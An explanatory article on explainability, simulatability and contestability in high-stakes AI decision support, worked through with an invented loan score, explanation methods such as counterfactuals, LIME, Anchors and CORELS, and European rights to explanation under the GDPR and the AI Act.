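# Explainability, simulatability and contestability in high-stakes AI decision support

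## What it means to explain, predict and contest a recommendation

A decision support system is software that gives a recommendation, score or forecast to the person making a decision. The overseer is the person who receives this output and may accept, change or reject it, such as a doctor, loan officer, judge or commander. The decision-subject is the person the decision is about, such as a patient, borrower or defendant.

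Explainability is a system's capacity to give reasons or information about why it produced an output. Simulatability is how well a person can predict the system's outputs, including on changed or new inputs. Contestability is the availability of the information, procedure and authority needed to challenge a recommendation or decision and have it reversed. Discussions of trustworthy AI often fail to distinguish these properties, but a system can have any one of them without the others. Researchers disagree about which of them oversight depends on most, and some hold that a good record in testing matters more than all of them.

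### What oversight is for

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and assigns a different responsibility to each. With a loan, the system predicts whether the applicant will repay and recommends refusal, but the loan officer decides to refuse, and the bank then sends the letter. One can challenge the prediction as inaccurate or unfair, and the recommendation for relying on a ground that the lender may not use. One can challenge the decision if the officer adopted the recommendation by reflex or had no real chance to override it. For execution, the questions are whether the bank had permission to act and whether it can undo the action.

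A recommendation can itself count as the decision. In *SCHUFA*, the European Court of Justice treated a credit score as the decision where the lender adopts it without further consideration. So whether a system counts as decision support depends partly on what the overseer does with its output, whatever the vendor calls the product.

A 2016 US statute, the subject of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), excludes certain decision support software from the legal category of medical devices. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, lists criteria for this exclusion. They include that the software is intended to support or advise a healthcare professional, and that it lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. The EU's AI Act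 places heavier duties on high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes in that class even systems that only help judges analyse a case or draft a judgment.

One of oversight's two jobs is to catch wrong recommendations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. It measures the success of oversight by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. In the least demanding form of oversight, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the person must recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most ambitious aim is for the person and system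 together to do better than either alone, which requires the overseer to reject bad recommendations while keeping good ones.

People here worry most about overreliance, which means following a recommendation when it is wrong. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, names this danger, particularly for systems that supply recommendations for people to decide on. Overseers must be able to stay aware of it, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. Nobody has to comply yet, and Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that the EU moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

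A loan officer also has to answer for the decision. A borrower can ask him why the bank turned her down and hold the bank to his reply. But he can only answer for what he could have changed, and Gaube and colleagues warn against arrangements that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Explanations and predictions can supply epistemic access, but an officer who understands a score perfectly still lacks causal power if he isn't allowed to depart from it.

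*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that most research on automation bias and overreliance takes the overseer's perspective. The decision-subject is in a different position. For example, a loan officer sees many files, may know the scoring rule, and may have authority to set a score aside. The borrower sees one letter and has no authority, but she knows things about her own life that aren't in any file.

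### A loan score, worked through

Take an invented lender whose system computes a score from three facts:

score = 10 × (income ÷ €10,000) − 15 × (missed payments) + 2 × (years in the job)

The system recommends approval for scores of 30 points or more and refusal for lower scores. One applicant has an income of €40,000, two missed payments and five years in the job. These give 40 − 30 + 10 = 20 points, so the system recommends refusal.

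| Case | Income | Missed payments | Years in the job | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's file | €40,000 | 2 | 5 | 20 | Refuse |
| The same file with €10,000 more | €50,000 | 2 | 5 | 30 | Approve |
| Another applicant | €60,000 | 4 | 5 | 10 | Refuse |
| The first file, corrected | €40,000 | 1 | 5 | 35 | Approve |

The loan officer tells the applicant, "With €10,000 more you would have been approved." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output. It is true because the extra income brings the score to exactly 30.

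Suppose the applicant now has to predict the decision for someone with €60,000, four missed payments and the same five years in the job. She has just heard that €50,000 would have been enough, so she may well expect approval. But the score is 60 − 60 + 10 = 10, which is worse than her own. Her prediction would be a guess, because her explanation gave no indication that missed payments count, or of how much each one lowers the score. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls a new case such as this one "unsimulatable", because its annotators would judge that the original input, the output and the explanation together entail no output for it.

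Other explanations would have been just as true. She would have scored 35 with one fewer missed payment, or 30 with five more years in the job. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) treat the existence of several true explanations as a serious difficulty, because a lender can choose the one that suits it.

Suppose next that the officer has the whole formula. He can correctly predict every case, including the one with €60,000. But one of the two missed payments in the first file belongs to someone else with the same name as the applicant. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) lists this kind of mix-up among the ways errors get into a file. The officer cannot see the mistake. He deducts fifteen points for each of the two missed payments, gets the same score of 20 as the system,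 and concludes that all is in order. Without the other person's missed payment, the score would be 40 − 15 + 10 = 35 and the lender would approve the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues write *x* for a person's true features and *x̃* for the features on file. The lender's formula computes a score from *x̃*, so fully understanding the formula means fully understanding only that step. The namesake's payment is a difference between *x* and *x̃* that arises before the formula is applied.

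The applicant herself is the one likely to notice, since she knows that she missed a single payment. For that she has to see the file, and she can do without the formula. To find out whether the mistake mattered, she could use what-if access, meaning permission to run the model on inputs of one's own choosing: she enters one missed payment in place of two and reads off 35. She still needs somebody to accept her evidence, correct the file and reopen the decision. (A correct file would not remove every doubt, because of predictive multiplicity, which is disagreement about one case among models that are equally accurate overall; another score as good as this one might have treated her differently.)

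### Transparent models and explanations after the fact

The lender's formula and the officer's remark about €10,000 both make a system understandable, and for a long time the word "interpretability" covered both. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word had no agreed meaning and that people were using it for several distinct ideas. Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation.

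Transparency has three levels in this scheme:

- Simulatability concerns the entire model. A person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For linear models, for instance, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, while deep learning offers no such assurance on new problems.

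The loan score is simulatable, because a clerk can compute it by hand, and decomposable, because its inputs (income, missed payments and years in the job) have plain meanings. If the lender fitted the weights with a standard linear method, the score also has algorithmic transparency. Changing the model can remove one of these properties and leave others intact. With three hundred inputs, the type of formula and the training method would be the same, but nobody could compute the score by hand. If the lender instead replaced "missed payments" with a composite of forty account variables, the sum would stay short, but the loan officer could not interpret that term.

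Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, because a compact neural network might be more transparent than a sufficiently unwieldy version of any of them. In a decision tree, the number of branches can grow much faster than the length of the path that a single case takes, so an officer could trace one applicant through a tree too large for anyone to grasp as a whole.

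The parts of a model can also mislead even when each has a clear meaning. In Lipton's example, a model may associate vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether it includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, the 2 points per year in the job need not mean that staying in a job makes anyone more likely to repay.

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a model's output after the model has produced it, without making the model simpler. It may be a written reason, a picture of what the model responds to, a simple approximation of the model that holds near one case, or a set of similar past cases. The officer's remark about €10,000 is a post-hoc explanation, and so are the reasons people give for their own decisions, since nobody can step through the workings of a judge's brain. Post-hoc explanations appeal to developers, who can keep an opaque model with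 all its accuracy and add the explanation afterwards.

An explanation may differ from the actual cause of an output. Faithfulness is how far the explanation reflects what determined that output. The officer's remark is faithful, though incomplete, because income does enter the score in that way. Suppose, though, that a language model had read the file, recommended refusal and given a short employment history as its reason. This self-explanation, a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer, could sound sensible even if the missed payments had driven the output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) examines two kinds of self-explanation, the reasoning a model writes before answering and the justification it gives afterwards. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) offers a practical standard for both, which is that a faithful explanation should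 tell the reader what would change the model's behaviour.

Lipton worried that developers who tune explanations to please people would, on purpose or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He cited a human precedent in admissions, where institutions attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" but often used these explanations to disguise racial or gender discrimination.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, keep the three levels of transparency. They define explainability as the details or reasons that make a model's functioning clear or easy to understand for a particular audience. A table of weights might make a model clear to a loan officer but not to the applicant.

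### Simple models and people who can predict them

In Lipton's sense, simulatability is a property of a model that can be estimated from the model's size. The word has since also come to mean a person's ability to predict a model's output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) proposed tests in which people receive an explanation and an input and have to state the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes simulatability as the degree to which a person can correctly predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. Measurements of this ability depend as much on the person and what they have seen as on the model.

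People cannot always predict what a simple model will output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue that nobody can manipulate or measure interpretability directly. Designers can vary features such as the number of inputs or the visibility of the weights, and researchers can then measure what people can do. In their first experiment, people guessed what a linear model would predict for the price of New York apartments. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, but some people saw two inputs and others saw eight, with the weights visible or hidden. People who saw a two-input model with its weights guessed best. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, behind even the people who saw no weights, though this last comparison comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. A person with a pencil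 can easily calculate an eight-term sum, so the model was simulatable by Lipton's criterion, but the participants, who estimated by eye, could not simulate it well.

Oversight depends on whether an officer can actually predict the system's output, since a formula he could work through in principle gives him no foresight if he misjudges it in practice. Even a perfect score on a test of this ability shows only that he can predict the system. The officer with the lender's formula, for example, correctly predicts that the system will produce 20 points for the applicant with the namesake.

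### Contesting a decision, changing the next one, justifying the model

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, distinguish explainability from contestability by purpose. Explainability increases people's understanding of a system, and contestability lets them challenge and appeal its decisions. They add that technical, design and legal researchers don't always mean the same things by these words. The two are also easy to confuse in practice. In earlier design workshops described in the paper, participants asked to invent ways of contesting decisions often proposed features closer to explanation.

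Lipton suggested that an explanation can help someone challenge a decision only if it rests on falsifiable propositions and there is some natural way to dispute them and change the decision if they turn out false. The applicant can use a bank statement to dispute "Your file shows two missed payments", but the remark about €10,000 is true, so it gives her nothing to dispute.

Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, as giving the decision-subject information she can use to support a demand that the decision be withdrawn. They treat legal guarantees as a background condition. The wider definition includes procedure and authority, and it also allows for an overseer who wants to challenge a recommendation. The advantage of the narrow definition is that anyone who uses it has to specify how good the information must be. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to start a review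 from evidence sufficient to overturn the decision, and they require only the first. The applicant's bank statement might be enough to start a review. Before overturning the refusal, the lender would probably want to confirm the payment record with whoever supplied it and run the score again.

Recourse is guidance on what a person can change to get a better decision next time, assuming the present one is correct. "Earn €10,000 more and apply again" is recourse. The lender is trying to estimate whether the applicant would repay, and Freiesleben and colleagues use that fact to distinguish recourse from contestation. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid and tries to change both that fact and the decision, while one who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid and wants the decision to reflect that. Recourse is bad advice for the applicant with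 the namesake, because she might spend years raising her income to make up for a payment that a stranger missed.

Recourse also differs from contestation in presuming that the lender and the decision-subject cooperate. Contestation is adversarial, as Huang and Grote stress, because the decision-subject has to find the error and the lender may prefer that nobody does.

Huang and Grote distinguish both from justification, which concerns whether using a model is defensible for the whole population it will be applied to. Developers and institutions bear the burden of justification. Experts check how reliably the model performs, whether it performs similarly for different groups, and whether the quantity it predicts is a fair proxy for the one that matters. The public receives the result as an assurance, for instance in a model card, a short document on the model's performance and the value judgements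 in its design. A score that is right about 95 applicants in 100 may be entirely justified in this sense and still be wrong about the applicant with the namesake. If she wins her case, the correction of her file is little evidence about whether the lender should use the score. Some accounts of contestability include complaints about a system as a whole. Huang and Grote exclude them, arguing that a person contesting one refusal and a public judging a whole model may need quite different information.

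Their account assumes full automation and sets decision support aside as a harder problem. When an officer decides with the help of a recommendation, he can misuse a sound one and make a bad decision, or use his discretion to make up for a faulty one. A refused borrower may then have grounds to contest the score, the officer's use of it, or both. Before choosing which to contest, she would have to find out how much weight the officer had given to those 20 points.

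## The case for explaining each recommendation

A borrower who is refused a loan could start by asking the lender for its reasons. On one view of oversight, the lender owes her an explanation and its loan officer needs one too, because both can check the reasons against what they know. The borrower knows how many payments she has missed. The officer may know that an applicant with only a year in her job lost her previous one when a factory closed, and so give her short time in the job less weight than the formula does.

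### Why institutions might owe people reasons

Vredenburgh (2022) made the best-known moral argument for this view in *The Right to Explanation*. The argument starts from informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent her interests to an institution and to pursue her goals under its rules. Employers, lenders and public agencies have power over people who often can't avoid dealing with them. These people need to know what counts in their favour under the rules so that they can plan ahead. A borrower who learns that a missed payment lowers her score by 15 points, while €10,000 of extra income raises it by only 10, has good reason to pay her bills before she looks for a better job. People also need to know how an institution applied the rules to them so that they can hold it to account afterwards. Vredenburgh argues that the interest in informed self-advocacy is important enough to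 ground a right to explanation.

Huang and Grote discuss one of her cases. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs and was rejected after taking personality tests. The resulting lawsuit alleged that the tests were irrelevant to the work and led employers to reject people with certain mental health conditions. To make that complaint, Behm needed to know that, under the algorithm, a better test result would have got him an interview.

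In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) places Vredenburgh's argument among several procedural ones. According to these arguments, it matters that people can influence decisions about themselves, even if the outcomes would be the same. Lazar (2024), for instance, treats explanation as a condition of democratic legitimacy, because AI systems create new power relations and strengthen old ones.

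Some critics object that such a right would demand more transparency than service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice normally offers, and so hold software to a higher standard than people. This objection is strong against a demand for every detail of a model's workings, but much weaker against a demand for a sentence like the officer's remark about €10,000, since, as Huang and Grote point out, a computer can easily generate such sentences.

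Selbst and Barocas (2018) make a different argument in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, that an explanation lets people test a model against their intuitions about what should count. Suppose a lender's model deducted points from applicants who fill in the form in capital letters. A loan officer who saw this would ask what capital letters have to do with repayment, and might find that the pattern was a coincidence in the developers' data. They also see a limit to this test, because people value machine learning partly for finding patterns that nobody would have guessed. Typing in capitals might really predict default, and intuition can't settle whether it does, so Selbst and Barocas also want developers to document how they built the model and why they made their choices. Intuition is a better guide when the model's reason is plainly forbidden, or when the overseer has information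 about the case that the system lacks.

In a hospital, the person overseeing a system can often have information that the system lacks. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system under development that predicts, among other things, how much longer each patient will stay in intensive care. When the unit is full, its coordinators have to decide whom they can move to another ward, and they have usually relied on experience and an intuitive sense of the patient's condition. If a coordinator saw that a short predicted stay was based mainly on one blood reading, and knew that the sample was bad, she could disregard the prediction. If she saw only the number of days, she would not know that it depended on that sample.

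### How to compute an explanation

The officer can read the reasons for a recommendation directly from a three-line formula. For opaque models, researchers have developed methods of explaining the output by altering the inputs and observing how it changes.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the standard way to find counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. The aim is to find the smallest change to the file that produces the wanted output. Write *x* for the applicant's file, *x′* for an altered file, *f(x′)* for the system's output on the altered file and *y′* for the output she wanted. The computer then searches for the *x′* that minimises

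λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new output is from the target, and *d* measures how far the altered file is from the real one. λ sets the balance between them. If the search settles on a file whose output is still too far from the target, the computer raises λ and searches again. To calculate *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by the amount that feature typically varies in the population (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results. Without the division, a change of one euro would count as much as one missed payment.

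The applicant with an income of €40,000, two missed payments and five years in the job scored 20 and needed 30. Any score of 30 or more is enough, so the first term only has to measure how far her score falls below 30. Suppose that missed payments typically vary by one and years in the job by four. The table gives the distances for two populations, one with widely spread incomes and one with incomes closer together.

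| Change to the file | New score | Distance if incomes typically vary by €20,000 | Distance if incomes typically vary by €8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 more income | 30 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| One missed payment fewer | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Five more years in the job | 30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In both columns, no combination of changes is better than the best single change. So in the first population the lender tells her that €10,000 more would have been enough, and in the second that one fewer missed payment would have been enough, even though the formula and her file are the same in both. If one of the missed payments belongs to her namesake, the second explanation leads her to the error, while the first directs her attention elsewhere.

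Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. LIME approximates the model near one case with something simple enough to read:

1. The computer makes many altered copies *z* of the file.
2. It runs the system on each copy and records the output *f(z)*.
3. It gives each copy a weight *π(z)*, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the real file.
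4. It fits a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by minimising the sum of *π(z)* × (*f(z)* − *g(z)*)² over all the copies, plus a penalty for complexity.
5. It presents the weights in *g* as the explanation.

If the lender's system outputs the score, LIME recovers the formula's own weights, provided that the simple model may use all three facts.

LIME gives a less tidy result if the system outputs only a recommendation, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Suppose the copies vary the applicant's income by up to €5,000 and her years in the job by up to two, but all keep the two missed payments. The highest-scoring copy gets 45 − 30 + 14 = 29, so the system refuses every copy and LIME gives each feature a weight of zero, as if nothing in the file mattered. Now suppose the copies differ only in missed payments, with one, two or three of them. The scores are 35, 20 and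 5, and the outputs are 1, 0 and 0. If the copies with one and three missed payments carry equal weight, the best straight line falls by 0.5 for each missed payment, although the recommendation changes only between one and two. The explanation LIME gives the officer therefore depends on the neighbourhood somebody chose.

In *Anchors* (2018), the same three researchers tried to make explicit which cases an explanation covers. An anchor is a rule for which nearly all cases that satisfy it get the same output, whatever their other features are. The search starts with an empty rule and adds conditions from the applicant's file. For each candidate rule, the computer samples altered files that satisfy it and measures the share that get the same output as the original, which is the rule's precision. It takes more samples for promising candidates, keeps the rules whose precision is confidently above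 a threshold such as 95%, and chooses the one with the greatest coverage, meaning it applies to the most cases. For the loan, one such rule would be "at most €40,000, at least two missed payments and at most nine years in the job". Nobody who satisfies it can score more than 40 − 30 + 18 = 28, so the system always refuses them. A reader can see that the rule doesn't cover someone who earns €60,000.

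Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, objects that LIME and similar methods only approximate the model's reasoning, and do so less reliably as models become more complex. Douglas argues that they are therefore too weak a basis for overturning an unfair decision, and that lenders should fully automate decisions only with models that people can interpret directly. In the worked example, LIME does only approximate the model's reasoning. The objection applies less well to counterfactuals, because the lender can run the altered file and confirm that the system approves it. Douglas also accepts that interpretable models tend to be less accurate, but Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

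### Choosing among true explanations

Several counterfactuals are true of the refused borrower, and looking for the smallest change doesn't settle which one she should hear. In an example from Huang and Grote, a rejected job applicant named Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, which is the smallest change that would have worked. He would also have been hired if he were white, but the search doesn't report this because it is a larger change by the chosen measure. Huang and Grote argue that he should still be able to rely on this second counterfactual, since any measure of similarity between people is open to dispute.

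An employer in this position may prefer the explanation about experience, and can give it without lying. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025) call this sort of selection "explanation hacking". They propose requiring whichever explanation best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough. Kenji's race might not be the main reason for his rejection, but if it made any difference, he has grounds to complain.

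The alternative is to hand over every counterfactual that could matter, and their number grows quickly. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. Somebody therefore has to check combinations as well as single changes, which means three checks for two yes-or-no features and 1,023 for ten. One explanation also can't serve every purpose. An explanation meant for recourse has to cover things the applicant can change, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as race or age. A lender that searches only for recourse will therefore exclude most of the counterfactuals that would reveal discrimination.

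Lay people may also be unable to use the explanations they receive. Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that a person needs both statistical literacy and domain knowledge to interpret an algorithmic explanation correctly, and that most decision-subjects lack them. This seems right about a list of LIME weights. Counterfactuals are easier to follow, and Huang and Grote cite psychological research in which children learn to reason about how the past might have gone differently between the ages of five and twelve. But a person may understand a counterfactual and still not know what to do with it. Behm also had to show that his illness had lowered his test score and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same explanation might have no evidence. Vredenburgh answers that experts may help people interpret and use what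 they are told, which is reasonable, though it makes the right more expensive to provide.

### The right to an explanation in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a right of this kind. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask whether an organisation makes automated decisions about her and, if it does, demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, ruling that it does.

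The case began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company argued in court that a trade secret excused it from telling her more, and lost in 2019. It still gave her no new information, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough. The company had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had given her a score that indicated very good credit standing.

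CK then asked a Vienna court to enforce the ruling, and the court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

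The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Complexity doesn't excuse the company from this duty, but a complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't fulfill it, because most people couldn't follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It linked this duty to the rights in Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision, which people can't fully use without knowing the reasons.

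In the lending example, the remark about €10,000 has the form the Court suggested. On its own it would probably fall short, because it mentions only one of the three facts the lender used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that doesn't bind the Court, adds that she should be able to understand how the lender used her data. This limits selective explanation somewhat, since the lender can't leave out the missed payments altogether. But the judgment has no rule on which of several true counterfactuals the lender must give.

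Another part of the same article might help the applicant with the namesake more. Its opening words entitle a person to the data itself, so that she can check whether it is correct. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated this right as separate from the right to an explanation. CK could also demand the credit profile the operator had relied on, and an explanation of why it differed so much from the favourable one she had received.

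If a company considers the information a trade secret, or if disclosing it would reveal other people's data, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that an Austrian law that generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR. An official can therefore compare the lender's explanation with the real formula even if the borrower never sees the formula.

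The judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, including scores that a lender simply adopts, as in *SCHUFA*. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the decision may fall outside that category.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers much of the gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person has a right to an explanation if an organisation decides about her using output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so a borrower could use the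 article to ask how much weight the officer gave to her 20 points. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR comes first for automated refusals.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for a broad reading. BEUC notes that both laws use the word "meaningful" and wants the Court's interpretation to carry over. It wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly whenever they refuse to explain. It also wants the explanation to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that the person can complain to a market surveillance authority. These proposals go well beyond the article's wording, which mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and BEUC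 itself asks for official guidelines to support its reading.

The starting date is also uncertain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex later postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, but those are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the August date still seems to apply. However, the regulation also postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. For most systems already in use before Chapter III takes effect, the amended Act will apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could argue on either ground that its present scoring system is not yet covered.

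### The argument from better outcomes

Buijsman judges a duty to explain by its results, as opponents of the duty usually do. They argue that requiring explainable systems when opaque ones are more accurate leads to more wrong diagnoses and bad loans. Buijsman argues that explanation often leads to better results, because the decisions people make with a system can be more or less accurate than the system itself.

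People may ignore good advice. In one experiment Buijsman cites, participants trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. This was mostly because they kept their first answer when the system disagreed. People may also stop paying attention, which is what happened when recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. Good reasons for each recommendation could help with both problems, since they make it easier to recognize good advice and to check for bad advice.

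The second part of Buijsman's argument concerns what happens after a mistake. A borrower who has seen her file can correct a fact in it, but to argue that 15 points is too harsh a deduction for a single missed payment, she has to know that the lender deducts them. Developers also need to know why an error happened to stop it from recurring. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess the cause from the shape and colour, but most errors are subtler. An institution that can't trace its errors will go on making them, and an accuracy test on the day of deployment won't measure the harm from that repetition.

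Buijsman concedes that the argument is weakest where it moves from "good reasons would help" to "explanation tools help". In most experiments, showing people counterfactuals or the importance of each feature has improved their decisions little or not at all. Buijsman replies that these tools also fail to make people better at predicting the system, so they probably don't convey understanding, and their failure is weak evidence about what real understanding would do. That is a fair reading of the experiments, but it means that, for opaque models, the argument rests largely on explanations that nobody can yet provide. Buijsman does cite a few studies in which overreliance fell when people were given explanations designed to make one particular task easier to check. If an opaque system produces better results despite these problems, Buijsman grants that the argument from outcomes no longer counts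 against it, and only the procedural arguments remain.

The resulting practical proposal is to ensure that a person can explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the system. One system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests to doctors, who make a diagnosis from results they understand. A health insurer automatically pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the others to employees, who assess them without AI help. A lender could copy the insurer by automatically approving high-scoring applicants and passing the rest to a loan officer who never sees the score. If the officer refused the applicant with the namesake, she would receive the officer's own reasons, presumably including the missed payment that isn't hers.

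## The case for systems whose behaviour people can predict

A loan officer who sees a score with each file has to decide whether to follow it. On another view of oversight, he most needs to know how the system treats applicants in general and for which of them it tends to fail. An explanation of one output may help him judge that output, but it tells him little about either.

Suppose a lender's system is right about 95 of every 100 applicants, ten of the 100 are self-employed, and four of the five errors concern self-employed people. A loan officer who knows this can check those ten files carefully and have a good chance of catching four errors, while one who knows only the 95% figure has to check all 100 files with equal care. Lipton similarly argued that people deciding whether to hand control to a model might care about which cases it gets right as well as how many. They lose nothing by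 handing over control if the model errs only where people would err too, but they have a reason to keep supervising it if it errs on cases that people get right.

A lender can help its loan officer predict what a model will do by using one simple enough to work through by hand, or by keeping a complex model and helping the officer learn how it behaves.

### Models simple enough to work through

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the black box, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, the user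 doesn't know which cases are in the other 10%, and so doesn't know when to distrust it.

A model that reproduces another system's outputs may rely on different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to reproduce them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race except through those correlations.

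Another of Rudin's objections concerns when to depart from advice. A judge often knows things that aren't in the data, such as that a crime was much worse than the charge suggests. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to allow for it separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the model were a short formula, they could see the omission. With a simple model, the overseer can therefore see what has been left out, which is where her own knowledge is most useful.

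Simple models also leave less room for input errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get each fact wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The lender's formula needs only three facts, so about 3% of its forms will contain an error.

As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin offers a complete model for predicting arrest within two years:

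- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had similar rates of true and false positives to COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

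share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is how much accuracy the designer would give up to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to exclude most of them. It found the best list in under a minute.

A related algorithm, RiskSLIM, produces scores with small whole-number weights. One such score uses five facts about age and earlier arrests to predict arrest within three years of release. Someone released at 45 with no earlier arrests gets −1 point, a risk of 11.9%. Someone released at 22 with the same record gets 1 point, a risk of 50%. A judge can work this out in her head and see how heavily the score relies on age.

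### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Like Buijsman, Rudin argues that a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one, at least for data that comes in meaningful columns such as income and missed payments. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one that Rudin helped build won a prize.

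Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Because data are finite, many different models may be almost as accurate as the best one. If this group (the "Rashomon set") is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. The argument depends on predictive multiplicity, meaning that similarly accurate models can disagree about individuals. A lender that replaces its black box with an equally accurate simple model will therefore probably refuse some people it would have approved and approve some it would have refused.

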